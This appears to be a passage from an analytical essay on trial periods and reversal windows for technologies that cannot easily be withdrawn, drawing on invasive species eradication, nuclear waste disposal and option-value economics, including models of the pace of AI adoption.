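# Trial periods for technologies that soon cannot be withdrawn

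## Why technologies are hard to test before they become hard to withdraw

A trial period is a stretch of limited use before a decision about wider use. Drug regulators, financial supervisors and ecologists all rely on trial periods, as do some companies that release AI models in steps. When people can withdraw a technology at any time, they can correct later whatever the trial missed. This is much harder when they can, in practice, withdraw it only for a while after its introduction. For example, a released organism spreads too far to eradicate, strangers copy a published AI model, or institutions come to depend on a service. A trial of such a technology has to produce its evidence while withdrawal is still practical, and nobody chooses when that period ends.

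The seaweed *Caulerpa taxifolia* is a well-documented case of such a date passing. Public aquariums grew this tropical alga as decoration, and in 1984 an employee of the Oceanographic Museum of Monaco saw it on the seabed below the building (Meinesz and Hesse, 1991, *Introduction et invasion de l'algue tropicale Caulerpa taxifolia en Méditerranée nord-occidentale*). According to the publisher of the biologist Alexandre Meinesz's *Killer Algae*, the patch then covered about a square yard, and one person could have pulled it out. When Meinesz first dived there in August 1989, it covered a hectare but still looked harmless to an untrained eye (Farrar, 2000, *Green menance in a sea of red tape*). Officials in France and Monaco each denied that the alga was in their jurisdiction. A year later divers reported it near Toulon, 150 km away, and by 2000 it had colonised some 120 sites from Spain to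 Croatia.

What followed was milder than forecast, at least in places. *A tale of two invaders* (Montefalcone, Morri and colleagues, 2015) documents a natural collapse of the alga on the Ligurian coast of Italy, from about 8,600 hectares in the late 1990s to no more than 150 hectares in 2009–2013. Scientists had at first expected it to spread by a factor of six each year, but Montefalcone and colleagues calculated a factor of 1.63 for its expansion in Liguria. So the people who could have removed the patch in 1984 lost control of the outcome, and nobody at the time could say how bad it would be.

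### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the standard account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's unwanted effects, people must know that it has or will have them and still be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, people can change a technology easily but know too little about its social effects to justify doing so. Later, when the effects are plain to see, changing it takes a lot of money and time (Collingridge, cited in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

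Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the effects on social life. Decades later these effects were obvious but very hard to alter. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, presents the reasoning as a formal dilemma. Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, and fail because early predictions are unreliable, or they react to the consequences as they unfold, and fail because the technology is hard to change by then.

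Technologies become rigid for several reasons. Collingridge described entrenchment, in which other technologies develop around the new one until changing it means changing many of them. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on some forty years of risk regulation, puts more weight on the interests of firms and users, who gather around a product and then resist limits on it. Experts can add to the resistance. Genus and Stirling recall Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to an erroneous threshold for safe exposure. Better knowledge would not remove all of these obstacles, because some of them affect how people interpret the evidence. The law review article cites Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argued that when a fishery's sustainable catch is uncertain, political pressure favours the estimate that allows more fishing.

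The dilemma also rests on assumptions that are open to question. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, identify three, which concern time, knowledge and the power to intervene. They add that Collingridge is not very specific about what he means by "early" and "late". This vagueness matters little for cars, because late control is expensive but possible. It is a serious problem for an organism or a file that spreads by itself, because the people in charge need to know roughly when "early" ends.

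### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge did not think that better forecasting would solve the problem. He followed the philosopher Karl Popper in holding that people will always make mistakes and that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance. People who decide about a new technology don't even have a complete list of possible outcomes to which they could assign probabilities. He therefore wanted decisions about technology to be what he called corrigible. A decision is corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, when the mistake does little damage, and when they can undo that damage quickly and cheaply. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open (economists call the value of keeping options open "option value").

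In practice, the advice means choosing many small units over a few large ones. Where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, options with low fixed costs are safer, because less money is lost if the choice was wrong. Someone also has to monitor the decision, which for Collingridge meant continuously scrutinising its real consequences to find errors. He was wary of long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, traits he studied in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also admitted that flexibility is usually expensive.

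Croy objects that developers cannot estimate in advance what it will cost to keep a technology correctable. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring for it either. A developer who is told that the most correctable path is best cannot know which path that is, or how much correctability to build in. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be too rare or trivial to justify the cost of preparing for them. When a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route can be more reasonable.

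This is a good argument against a general rule that every technology should be correctable. It is weaker where people can predict some of the consequences, and Croy thinks they usually can. The electric car was new in 1990, but forecasters could say far more about its consequences than anyone could about those of the car in 1908. On this view, the situation with most technologies is somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Croy wants developers to include some correctable options in their work, and to go slowly where experience has already revealed the dangers. A trial period suits such cases because it keeps a technology correctable for a limited time, and its organisers can at least try to estimate what that will require.

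Genus and Stirling's complaints are more political. They observe that many writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma but few engage with the rest of his work. They also find gaps in it. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to share in decisions about it, but he did not say how to identify them beforehand or how they would prevail against powerful interests. His preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which seem to demand fast and broad transformation. The word "control" also bothers them, because it suggests a machine with an operator.

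They keep a list of "Collingridge qualities": inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. They want people to judge an emerging technology by these qualities, which can be inspected now, instead of by forecasts of its outcomes. This is sensible advice for choosing between designs, but it helps less with timing, because a technology's reversibility can change. The spread of the alga at Monaco was easy to reverse in 1984 and very hard to reverse by 2000.

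*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the dilemma does less harm in practice than its bleakest version implies. New technologies often cause harm through familiar mechanisms. Regulators can foresee much of what a new engine will do to the air, for example, because chemists already understand combustion gases. Regulators tend to act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but then they catch up. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the risks are less well understood but better controlled, with layered safeguards and a manageable number of competent operators. However, the article counts catching up as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible change. That condition is in doubt for technologies with a point of no return.

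Knowledge from elsewhere can help. In June 2000 divers found *Caulerpa taxifolia* in a lagoon north of San Diego, and genetic analysis later matched it to plants in the Mediterranean. Some scientists wanted to study first how it would grow in California. The agencies decided to eradicate it, and treatment with tarpaulins and chlorine began 17 days after the discovery (Anderson 2005, *California's reaction to Caulerpa taxifolia*). According to the California Water Boards, success was announced on 12 July 2006. The agencies could act with almost no local evidence because there was already evidence from the Mediterranean, and the US government had listed the species as a noxious weed in 1999. The first place to receive a technology has no such record, so it may need a trial.

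### Trials, windows and closing dates

A *trial is* a limited use of a technology, meant to produce evidence for a later decision about wider use. *Deployment* is use at the intended scale, without the limits of a trial. These definitions apply whatever the organiser calls the exercise, so if a company opens a "pilot" to every customer for good, that is deployment. The alga's escape at Monaco was not a trial, because it was an accident and nobody was collecting evidence for a decision.

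*Withdrawal* means ending the use of a technology and, as far as possible, undoing its effects. The definition includes both because the effects can continue after the use ends. If the museum had emptied its tanks in 1990, the alga on the seabed would have kept growing.

The *reversal window* is the period during which withdrawal is feasible at an acceptable cost. Its length is partly a matter of judgement, because people can disagree about what cost is acceptable. California's campaign cost about $1.2 million a year by Anderson's figures, and the Los Angeles Times article *Biologists Score Rare Victory Under the Sea* put the total at $7 million. An official who thought that was too much to spend on removing a seaweed would have had to conclude that the window was already closed in June 2000.

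The *closing date* is the estimated end of the reversal window. It is usually a range, because spread and dependence build up gradually and people measure them badly. Even hindsight may not narrow the range much. Farrar, who tells the story largely from Meinesz's side, reports that after research in late 1991 it looked as if banning anchoring along two kilometres of coast might still contain the alga. But Meinesz and Hesse had already dived on a patch near Toulon in September 1990. The window at Monaco closed before 1990 or some time after 1991, depending on which fact one trusts.

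Discussions of temporary permission often confuse the closing date with the end of a trial or the expiry of a law or permit. A trial's organisers choose when it ends and can usually move that date. Legislators or regulators write the expiry date into the law or permit, often as a sunset clause, under which it lapses on that date unless someone renews it. The closing date depends on how fast an organism breeds, how fast users copy a file, or how soon institutions rebuild their routines around a service. Barriers to spread may delay it, but extending the permit will not.

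Confusing the end of a trial with the last date for safe withdrawal can give false comfort. A two-year permit to release an insect can expire while the insects go on breeding. When a six-month licence for an AI model ends, users may still have copies of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Organisers can also make the opposite mistake. If a trial stops because the money has run out, they may decide then, on less evidence than they could have gathered, even though the technology could be withdrawn safely for another ten years. A trial has to end early enough for people to read the results, reach a decision and carry out a withdrawal while it is still possible. An expiry date in a statute does not guarantee that they will have enough time.

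### The argument for a trial period

The case for putting a trial before deployment, when a technology has a closing date, rests on five premises:

1. Deployment may do harm that nobody yet knows about.
2. After some date, withdrawal is infeasible.
3. A trial can reveal the harm before that date.
4. Those in charge will act on what the trial reveals.
5. The expected harm that the trial avoids, meaning each possible harm weighted by its probability, exceeds the cost of the trial and of the delay.

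If all five premises hold, those in charge should run the trial and delay deployment until they have its results. The argument fails if any premise is false, and each can be false for different reasons in different fields.

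## What closes a reversal window, and how to estimate when

The case for a trial depends on withdrawal becoming infeasible after some date. To estimate that date, organisers have to know what withdrawal would involve and what is making it harder. Invasive species provide the best data, because agencies have tried to eradicate many of them and often recorded how far the species had spread and whether the attempt worked.

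### Stopping and undoing

*Reversible Experiments* (Bergen, 2015) calls a technology reversible if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable consequences. *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (Bergen, 2017) draws these two conditions from the history of nuclear power in India, France and the United States, and concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree. Hofbauer (2022) applies much the same definition to stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space.

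Some technologies meet one condition and fail the other. A country can shut down its reactors and so stop making nuclear waste, but the waste it already has will stay dangerous for thousands of years. Conversely, the United States has not yet buried any waste from civil power stations in a permanent repository, so it has none to dig up, but Bergen argues that it would still find the plan very hard to give up.

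This plan, known as geological disposal, is his test case. Engineers would seal the waste in canisters, surround them with clay and other barriers, and leave them in stable rock deep underground. The site is meant to stay safe without anyone looking after it. The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an OECD body, wants countries to develop these sites in reversible steps. NEA (2019) calls it prudent to choose technologies that are as reversible as possible, because a repository takes many decades to develop, during which science and public demands may change and builders may need to fix errors. Workers could retrieve the waste until the repository's final closure, perhaps a century after the first packages go in, though retrieval would become harder as they sealed the packages in place and backfilled the tunnels.

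Bergen, following an earlier critic, Barthe, thinks this arrangement conflicts with the reasons for it. The agency has argued that later generations may want to reuse the fuel or make it harmless, or may have to act if the repository performs badly. Those needs are most likely to arise late, when retrieval is very hard or impossible.

Bergen's account of undoing is useful beyond nuclear waste. He ranks four strategies by how closely they restore the earlier state. In remediation, people remove the source of the problem and the surrounding system recovers largely by itself. In reconstruction, they remove the source and also rebuild what it damaged. In containment, they leave the source in place behind barriers, and in compensation, they pay the victims when even containment fails. Geological disposal relies on containment. Bergen would prefer methods that destroy the waste, such as partitioning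 and transmutation, which could in theory cut its dangerous life to as little as 500–1,000 years. But he admits that these would need a large infrastructure that people might be unable to abandon, so making the consequences easier to undo could make the technology harder to stop.

Organisers who promise that they can withdraw a technology should therefore say which of the four strategies they mean. If they can offer only compensation, the reversal window was never open, because the technology's effects will continue after people stop using it.

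### What makes withdrawal harder

The simplest way a reversal window closes is that the technology spreads by itself. An organism that breeds outside its release site keeps spreading even if people stop releasing it. To estimate when the window will close, people need to know the area the organism occupies on at least two dates, the number of separate sites, the age at which it first reproduces and, for plants, how long the seeds survive. *Unified system describing factors related to the eradication of an alien plant* (Galera, 2022) lists 24 factors that affect the chance of eradication, with a scale for scoring each. They include how easily searchers can spot the plant and whether landowners will let them in.

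Copying can close a window much faster. Withdrawal works only if the organiser can reach everyone who holds a copy, which requires a complete list of holders. The date to watch for is the day a copy first reaches someone who has not agreed to delete it. For an AI model whose weights anyone can download, that is the day of publication.

Sunk investment and dependence close the window more slowly. Bergen takes the idea of micro-irreversibilities, decisions that take some money or effort to undo, from the economic historian Paul David. They hold a technology in place most firmly when they are linked, as in Collingridge's account of entrenchment. In the nuclear case they include reactors and storage casks, but also regulations, methods of risk assessment and habits of thought. A society can therefore commit itself to a technology before it has built much of it. Each year, organisers can estimate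 the cost of switching back, count the other systems that would have to change, and note when contracts end and equipment will need replacing. If the estimated cost rises by a fifth every year, they can work out roughly when it will exceed what they are willing to pay.

Sometimes a reversal window closes because the old alternative disappears. The US Atomic Energy Commission had planned for private plants to reprocess used fuel, which would have left less waste to bury. The plant at West Valley, New York, stopped work in 1972, and the owners of a second plant in Illinois abandoned it in 1974 after equipment failures. A third, in South Carolina, never opened, because President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely. After that, Bergen writes, geological disposal was the only part of the old programme that still had any promise, and it had to handle more waste that stayed radioactive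 for longer. Organisers can measure what capacity remains in working plants, trained staff and suppliers, and how long a restart would take. They can also test it by going back to the old method for a week and seeing what fails.

Political constituencies are the mechanism whose closing date is hardest to estimate. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, and its successors continued the search for disposal sites. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 wrote geological disposal into law and aimed for working repositories by 1998. It gave only limited support to temporary storage, which could have become a reason for delay. In 1987 Congress narrowed the search to Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Obama administration abandoned that site in 2011, yet geological disposal remained the preferred solution. An observer can count the laws,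 budgets and agency mandates that presuppose a technology, and the firms and jobs that depend on it. These counts show whether the constituency is growing, but they can't be converted into a date the way hectares can.

The United States may also have kept to geological disposal because it is the best option. Bergen accepts that nobody can prove what planners would have done with a better option, but he argues that the alternatives look unrealistic partly because the programme left them so little money and attention. This is plausible, but his history fits either explanation. Other countries are going ahead with geological disposal too. Finland's Onkalo repository is entering operation and Sweden has issued construction licences, according to the geoscience magazine First Break. An estimate of when a window closes has to distinguish the two explanations. People who keep a technology because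 they like it may still be able to withdraw it, so a low rate of switching does not show that the window has closed.

### How large is too large?

*When is eradication of exotic pest plants a realistic goal?* (Rejmánek and Pitcairn, 2002) gives the best-known estimate of how large a weed infestation can grow before the reversal window closes. According to *Progress toward environmental weed eradication in New Zealand*, the data covered 53 invasions by 18 species, which a single agency in California had fought over 28 years. The agency could usually eradicate an infestation smaller than one hectare, but between one and 1,000 hectares it succeeded in only a quarter to a third of its attempts. Rejmánek and Pitcairn thought success very unlikely above about 1,000 hectares with the resources that agencies typically commit, because costs rose steeply with area.

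These figures imply that most of the decline comes early. An official who accepts a one-in-four chance can treat 1,000 hectares as the limit, but one who wants better than even odds has to act when the weed covers closer to one hectare.

Later work has argued that the threshold is too low for some weeds and too high for others. Panetta and Timmins (2004), in *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions*, point out that the threshold refers to gross area, the whole area that crews must search again after treatment. The net area, where they actually treat plants, can be far smaller. In the Californian lagoon where agencies eradicated *Caulerpa taxifolia*, the alga grew in patches across 42 hectares but covered only about 0.13. Panetta and Timmins think it may be possible to eradicate more than 1,000 hectares of a weed that is easy to see, reproduces slowly and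 has short-lived seeds. For some weeds of natural ecosystems, they put the limit perhaps ten times lower.

Western Australia succeeded on a larger scale, eradicating a pasture plant called burning bush from several thousand hectares scattered over 900 km. Records of where people had planted it no doubt helped. But Panetta (2015), in *Weed eradication feasibility*, reports that two of the most ambitious attempts ever had failed in the preceding decade. He proposes judging feasibility by how soon the plant matures, how long its seeds last in the soil, and how it disperses. The best targets mature slowly, leave few lasting seeds, and spread only short distances or only with people's help. The worst include some water plants that floods can carry a long way. On this evidence, 1,000 hectares is a reasonable starting figure for a little-known land weed, but a poor one when the species' traits are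 on record.

### What 136 campaigns showed

Pluess, Cannon and colleagues (2012), in *When are eradication campaigns successful?*, looked at a wider range of organisms to test four common assumptions: that campaigns succeed more often when officials react quickly, when the infestation is small, when officials know the organism and have prepared for it, and when the infestation is on an island. Earlier reviews had supported these assumptions mainly with case studies.

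Pluess and colleagues collected 136 eradication campaigns that began between 1914 and 2009 in 26 countries, against 75 species of invertebrates, plants, fungi, bacteria and viruses. They counted a campaign as a success only if authorities had officially declared the organism eradicated, so campaigns still running in December 2009 counted as failures. They graded the size of each infestation on a four-step scale, from a single small site to several countries. They compared statistical models with every combination of the four factors, and allowed for the tendency of campaigns against the same species to turn out alike.

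Pluess and colleagues found that 49% of the campaigns succeeded. Only the size of the infestation had a clear effect. Local campaigns did better than regional or national ones, although 32% of the national campaigns still succeeded. They found no significant effect of reaction time, preparedness or whether the campaign took place on an island.

The surprising result for reaction time does not show that delay is harmless. Authorities had reacted within a year in 74% of the campaigns, which left few slow ones for comparison. Pluess and colleagues also counted from the first record of the organism when its arrival date was unknown, so a campaign that began a week after discovery would count as fast even if the organism had been spreading unseen for ten years. Infestation size reflects that earlier spread, which may be why it predicts the outcome better. The area already occupied is therefore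 more useful than the time since discovery for estimating when the window will close.

The measure of preparedness was also coarse. It recorded whether a pest alert, risk analysis or eradication plan existed, but not whether anyone carried the plan out. Pluess and colleagues conclude that having a plan does not guarantee success, and that knowing little about a species does not justify inaction.

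The finding on size has weaknesses too, though it agrees with the Californian data. Large campaigns presumably take longer, so more of them would have been unfinished in 2009 and counted as failures. Also, 62% of the campaigns took place in artificial habitats such as farms and glasshouses, where eradication may be easier. Pluess and colleagues could find monetary costs for only 35% of the cases, so they could not test whether more money would have made the larger campaigns succeed.

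### The mussels of Cullen Bay

In 1999 officials in Darwin, in northern Australia, found an invasive mussel while it was still confined. Divers had surveyed the port in the dry season of 1998 and seen no sign of the black-striped mussel, a small species from the tropical western Atlantic. When they returned on 27 March 1999, they found it on almost every hull, rope and wall in Cullen Bay Marina. *Outbreak of Mytilopsis sallei* (Willan, Russell and colleagues, 2000) reports a density of 23,650 mussels per square metre and concludes that the outbreak had begun within the previous six months. That is long enough for several generations, since the mussel matures at four weeks and can produce 50,000 offspring, according to the Northern Territory Government's *Aquatic pest eradications*. The morning after the discovery, one of the scientists saw mussels on the hull of a motor yacht that was already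 in the lock, leaving the marina.

Ferguson (2000), in *The Effectiveness of Australia's Response to the Black Striped Mussel Incursion*, gives the official chronology. On 29 March a museum curator alerted the fisheries department. Within two days the territory's cabinet had approved spending without a fixed limit and changed the fisheries law so that officials could control the affected waters. Officials quarantined three marinas holding 223 vessels. Another 197 had recently left, including 57 from the prawn fleet, and police and quarantine officers built a database to trace them. Divers searched the harbour, and the only infestation they found outside the three marinas was on a few boats that had come from Cullen Bay.

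Workers then poured about 163 tonnes of liquid sodium hypochlorite and more than four tonnes of copper sulphate into Cullen Bay Marina and its lock. On 12 April they let some cleaned boats leave, but four days later they found live mussels on departing vessels and closed the marina again. Willan and colleagues date the last known live mussel to 18 April. All three marinas were open for normal use by 23 April. The response cost the territory more than A$2.2 million.

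Darwin had no emergency plan for marine pests, and little research had been published on the species. But its lock gates gave the infestation a boundary, and officials could list the boats that might have carried the mussel across it. The politics were also unusually easy, because nobody profited from the mussel and a national pearling industry worth A$350 million a year stood to lose from it. A technology on trial, by contrast, usually has owners and customers who want to keep it.

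The timing of the survey was partly luck. Because the two inspections were about seven months apart, the mussel could not have gone unnoticed for longer than that. With only yearly inspections, it would have had several more months to spread on boat hulls. An organiser estimating how much of the reversal window will remain at discovery should therefore start with the interval between inspections. A workshop that reviewed the response still criticised the delay in raising the alarm after the mussels were found.

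It is less certain that the window was about to close. Wells (2019), in *Environmental Emergency*, asks why the mussel failed to establish itself in the open harbour, and points out that it naturally lives in fresh or brackish water. If salinity held it back, officials had more time than they feared. They could not have known this in March 1999, and they had good reason to hurry because the mussel closely resembled the zebra mussel, which had caused great damage in North America. Even after they succeeded, the mussel could be reintroduced. In September 2000, two Indonesian fishing boats arrived in the harbour with it on their hulls.

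### Calculating a closing date

When something spreads at a steady rate, a rough closing date takes one line of arithmetic. The time left is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the present area and the largest area that people can still clear:

years left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present area)

Suppose a weed covers one hectare, doubles its area every year, and becomes impractical to eradicate at 1,000 hectares. Ten doublings turn one hectare into 1,024, so the reversal window is about ten years. If nobody notices the weed until it covers 30 hectares, only 3% of that limit, about five of the ten years have already passed.

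| Doubling time | Window from 1 hectare | Window from 30 hectares |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 10.0 years | 5.1 years |
| 2 years | 19.9 years | 10.1 years |
| 4 years | 39.9 years | 20.2 years |

The estimated time left is proportional to the doubling time but much less sensitive to the threshold. For the weed that doubles every year, the window closes 3.3 years later if the true limit is 10,000 hectares rather than 1,000, and 3.3 years sooner if it is 100. Losing 3.3 years is serious when only five remain, but a tenfold error in the doubling time would be far worse. Organisers with a small measurement budget should usually spend it on the rate of spread.

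The spread of *Caulerpa taxifolia* in the Mediterranean shows how wrong an early estimate of the growth rate can be. Meinesz saw one hectare of it in 1989. Scientists first expected it to grow sixfold a year, which would have brought it to 1,000 hectares in just under four years. At the yearly factor of 1.63 that Montefalcone and colleagues calculated for Liguria, it would have taken about fourteen. The estimated closing date would therefore have been 1993 at the first rate and 2003 at the second.

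Small mapping errors also matter. If surveyors find 30 hectares of the weed this year and found 15 last year, but last year's figure could be off by 20% either way, the weed may have grown by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5. That leaves between 3.8 and 6.9 years. A third survey next year would narrow the range, but by then a year of the remaining time would have passed.

The formula can mislead in other ways. If the 30 hectares are net area and the plants are scattered over 300 hectares, fewer than two doublings remain before the gross area reaches 1,000. Growth is also seldom steady. Some invasive plants stay in a small area for decades before they spread, and all slow down when they run out of habitat. The same arithmetic works for users of a service or copies of a file while their numbers grow at a steady rate, but no threshold for those cases has evidence comparable to the eradication data.

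### When the date is a slope, or can be moved

The cost of withdrawal usually rises gradually. In records of successful eradications of mammals and land plants, the cost per hectare has fallen by roughly 10% each time the area doubled, so the total cost has multiplied by about 1.8. If the 30-hectare weed would cost $1 million to clear today and its area doubles every year, a government willing to spend up to $5 million has a little under three years to remove it, and one willing to spend $20 million has about five. An estimate of the closing date should therefore state the budget it assumes. Cost estimates based on these records are probably too low, because people publish successes more readily than failures.

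A government can also push back the date by setting aside more for a final campaign, but under the same assumptions a tenfold increase in the budget adds only about four years. Slowing the spread may delay it longer. If barriers or partial control lengthen the weed's doubling time from one year to two, the 30-hectare infestation takes five years longer to reach 1,000 hectares. Whether that is cheaper depends on the species and the site. In Darwin, for example, the lock gates were already there, and workers dosed the locks with chlorine to keep live mussels from passing through.

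Where dependence closes the window, the equivalent is to keep the old system in working order. Bergen recommends keeping alternatives viable and limiting early commitment by institutions. Maintaining the old system means paying, perhaps for years, for idle staff and equipment, and budget holders will be tempted to cut them just when the new technology seems to be doing well.

A nuclear repository is unusual because its operators largely choose the closing date. They can keep the waste easier to retrieve by leaving the tunnels open longer, but someone has to guard and maintain the site the whole time. Geological disposal is meant to spare later generations that burden.

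## Whether to wait, run a trial or deploy at once

Even when organisers can estimate a closing date, they have to decide whether a trial is worthwhile. They could instead wait for better information or deploy straight away. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s, first for wild land and later for business investment and AI. Much of their disagreement is about how people find out that a technology is harmful.

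### An irreversible choice worth postponing

The standard analysis begins with Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered when to develop land that cannot be restored afterwards and may prove more valuable undeveloped. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Mäler's *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (2002) sets out their argument as a two-period decision, and the argument applies just as well to a technology.

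Suppose a government can deploy a technology this year or next, and can never withdraw it once it is deployed. Deploying now earns an extra $10 million in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the technology is harmless and brings in $50 million, and a 20% chance that it is harmful and costs $100 million. If the government deploys now, it can expect to gain 10 + 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = $30 million, so the project passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

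But suppose the government will learn by next year whether the technology is harmful. It can wait and deploy only if the technology proves harmless. It gives up the first $10 million and expects 0.8 × 50 = $40 million, which is $10 million better than deploying now. Mäler's inequality reduces to the same comparison, since it says waiting is better when the first-period gain is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss that waiting would avoid. Here the gain is $10 million and the expected loss is $20 million.

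If the government waited but learned nothing, it would deploy next year and expect $20 million. The information therefore adds $20 million to the value of waiting, an amount economists call the quasi-option value. This is easily confused with the $10 million by which waiting beats deploying now. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that environmental economists measure the value of learning for someone who has preserved the choice, while the option value in investment theory is the net advantage of postponing.

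In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) found the same confusion in a published critique of Arrow and Fisher. They point out that the value of the information is never negative, but acting at once can still be right. If the first-year gain in the example were $25 million, deploying now would be worth $45 million, so the government should do it, even though it could never undo the decision.

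This argument does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the calculation uses only expected values. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993), in *Global Environmental Risks*, say the argument requires an irreversible decision, better information later, and a positive average payoff from keeping the option open. They criticised two prominent studies of climate policy for leaving option value out.

The result changes if the government can still pay to withdraw the technology next year. Deploying now is then worth $50 million minus a fifth of the cost of withdrawal, since the government has a one-in-five chance of having to pay it. This is better than waiting if withdrawal costs less than $50 million. The government should therefore deploy the technology at once if it will still be able to withdraw it for less than that when the news arrives, and otherwise wait.

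Mäler shows that in the general case, where people can reverse a development at a fixed cost per unit, the prospect of better information can justify either more or less development at the start, depending on how much they would have done otherwise. He suggests that this may be why serious scholars disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions sooner.

### When waiting teaches nothing

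In Arrow and Fisher's analysis, the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. In what they call dependent learning, only development produces the information, and they accept that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the Californian coast. But they think independent learning is more common in environmental decisions, because biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest.

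Fisher and Hanemann also ask how much development it takes to get the information. Some critics of Arrow and Fisher had assumed that any amount would be enough. The answer greatly affects the value of a trial. In the table below, nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use. The trial puts it into use at 5% of full scale, so it earns 5% of the first-year gain and risks 5% of the permanent loss.

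| How the harm comes to light | Wait a year | Trial at 5% | Deploy at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone reveals it | $40m | $39.5m | $30m |
| Any use reveals it | $20m | $39.5m | $30m |
| The chance of detection equals the share of full use | $20m | $21.5m | $30m |

When any use reveals the harm, the trial is clearly the best choice, and it is almost as good as knowing beforehand whether the technology is harmful. When detection depends on scale, the same trial is worse than deploying at once. If the technology is harmful, the trial has only a 5% chance of revealing it, so the government loses most of the first year's gain and then usually deploys the technology anyway. With these figures, a trial at 5% scale is better than immediate deployment only if it has at least an even chance of revealing the harm.

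The best starting scale in the last row is 75%, which is worth about $31 million. Few people would call that a trial, but it leaves a quarter of the potential damage avoidable. In *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature*, Ekström, Kitapbayev and colleagues (2024) prove a related result: under certain conditions, investors who learn faster the more they invest should invest gradually instead of all at once or not at all.

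### Two models of how fast to adopt

A recent dispute about AI stems from the two kinds of learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) conclude that society should adopt a powerful new technology gradually. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) replies that learning often favours adopting it faster.

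| | Acemoglu and Lensman | Gans |
|---|---|---|
| How people learn of harm | Time passes, whatever the level of use | Use reveals it, and wider use reveals it sooner |
| Reversibility | Each sector has a set chance of being unable to switch back | Adoption is either fully reversible or fully irreversible |
| Size of the harm | Grows with the technology's capability | Stays the same per unit of use |
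| Result | Adopt slowly at first and faster later | Adopt faster if reversible; if not, it depends on how likely harm seems |

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses in many sectors, an outcome they call a "disaster". Some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to go back. Nobody knows beforehand whether there will be a disaster, but it becomes less likely with every year without one.

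In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times its output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60.

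They give two reasons why faster improvement can justify slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of it. With a discount rate of 4%, an endless stream of benefits growing at 3.8% is worth 500 times its first year, while one growing at 2.6% is worth about 71 times. A year's delay therefore loses roughly 0.2% of the total in the first case and 1.4% in the second.

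However, faster improvement brings the first uses of the technology forward, even though it delays the last ones. According to their formula, no sector should use the technology for about the first 18 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, but at 3.8% the first sectors should start after about nine years.

The small loss from delay also depends on the model's assumption that the new technology keeps improving at the same rate even if nobody uses it. If developers need users to improve it, a delay also postpones the improvements and loses much more. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values of their parameters are hugely uncertain and that early adoption might help people learn. The figures of 40 and 60 years are therefore illustrations rather than a schedule.

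Gans uses a simpler model with two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. To see what this implies, take a technology whose harm, if real, is four times its benefit, and count the second period at 90% of the first. Someone who could never learn anything should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25%. Someone who learns from use and can withdraw should adopt it fully up to a probability of about 39%, because the first period shows whether to continue. (The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft would give 61%, but it has a sign error in the last step.)

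If adoption is irreversible, the best starting scale depends on how likely people already think harm is. With Gans's payoffs and a 20% probability of harm, being able to learn from use lowers the best starting scale from full adoption to about 69%, so that less is at stake if bad news comes. At 26%, it raises the best starting scale from zero to about 47%. By about 29%, the information no longer justifies the risk, and the best starting scale is zero.

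Gans then puts Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption into his own model, under the name "lab learning", and gets their result that, when adoption is irreversible, learning can only slow it down. Their main disagreement is therefore over the factual question of how well tests before release work. Gans thinks they work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when a technology changes how people behave. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first but have wider effects once everyone uses it. His view is plausible for social harms, but less so for a model that could help someone attack computer networks, because specialists can test for that ability before release.

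### What changes when reversibility ends on a known date

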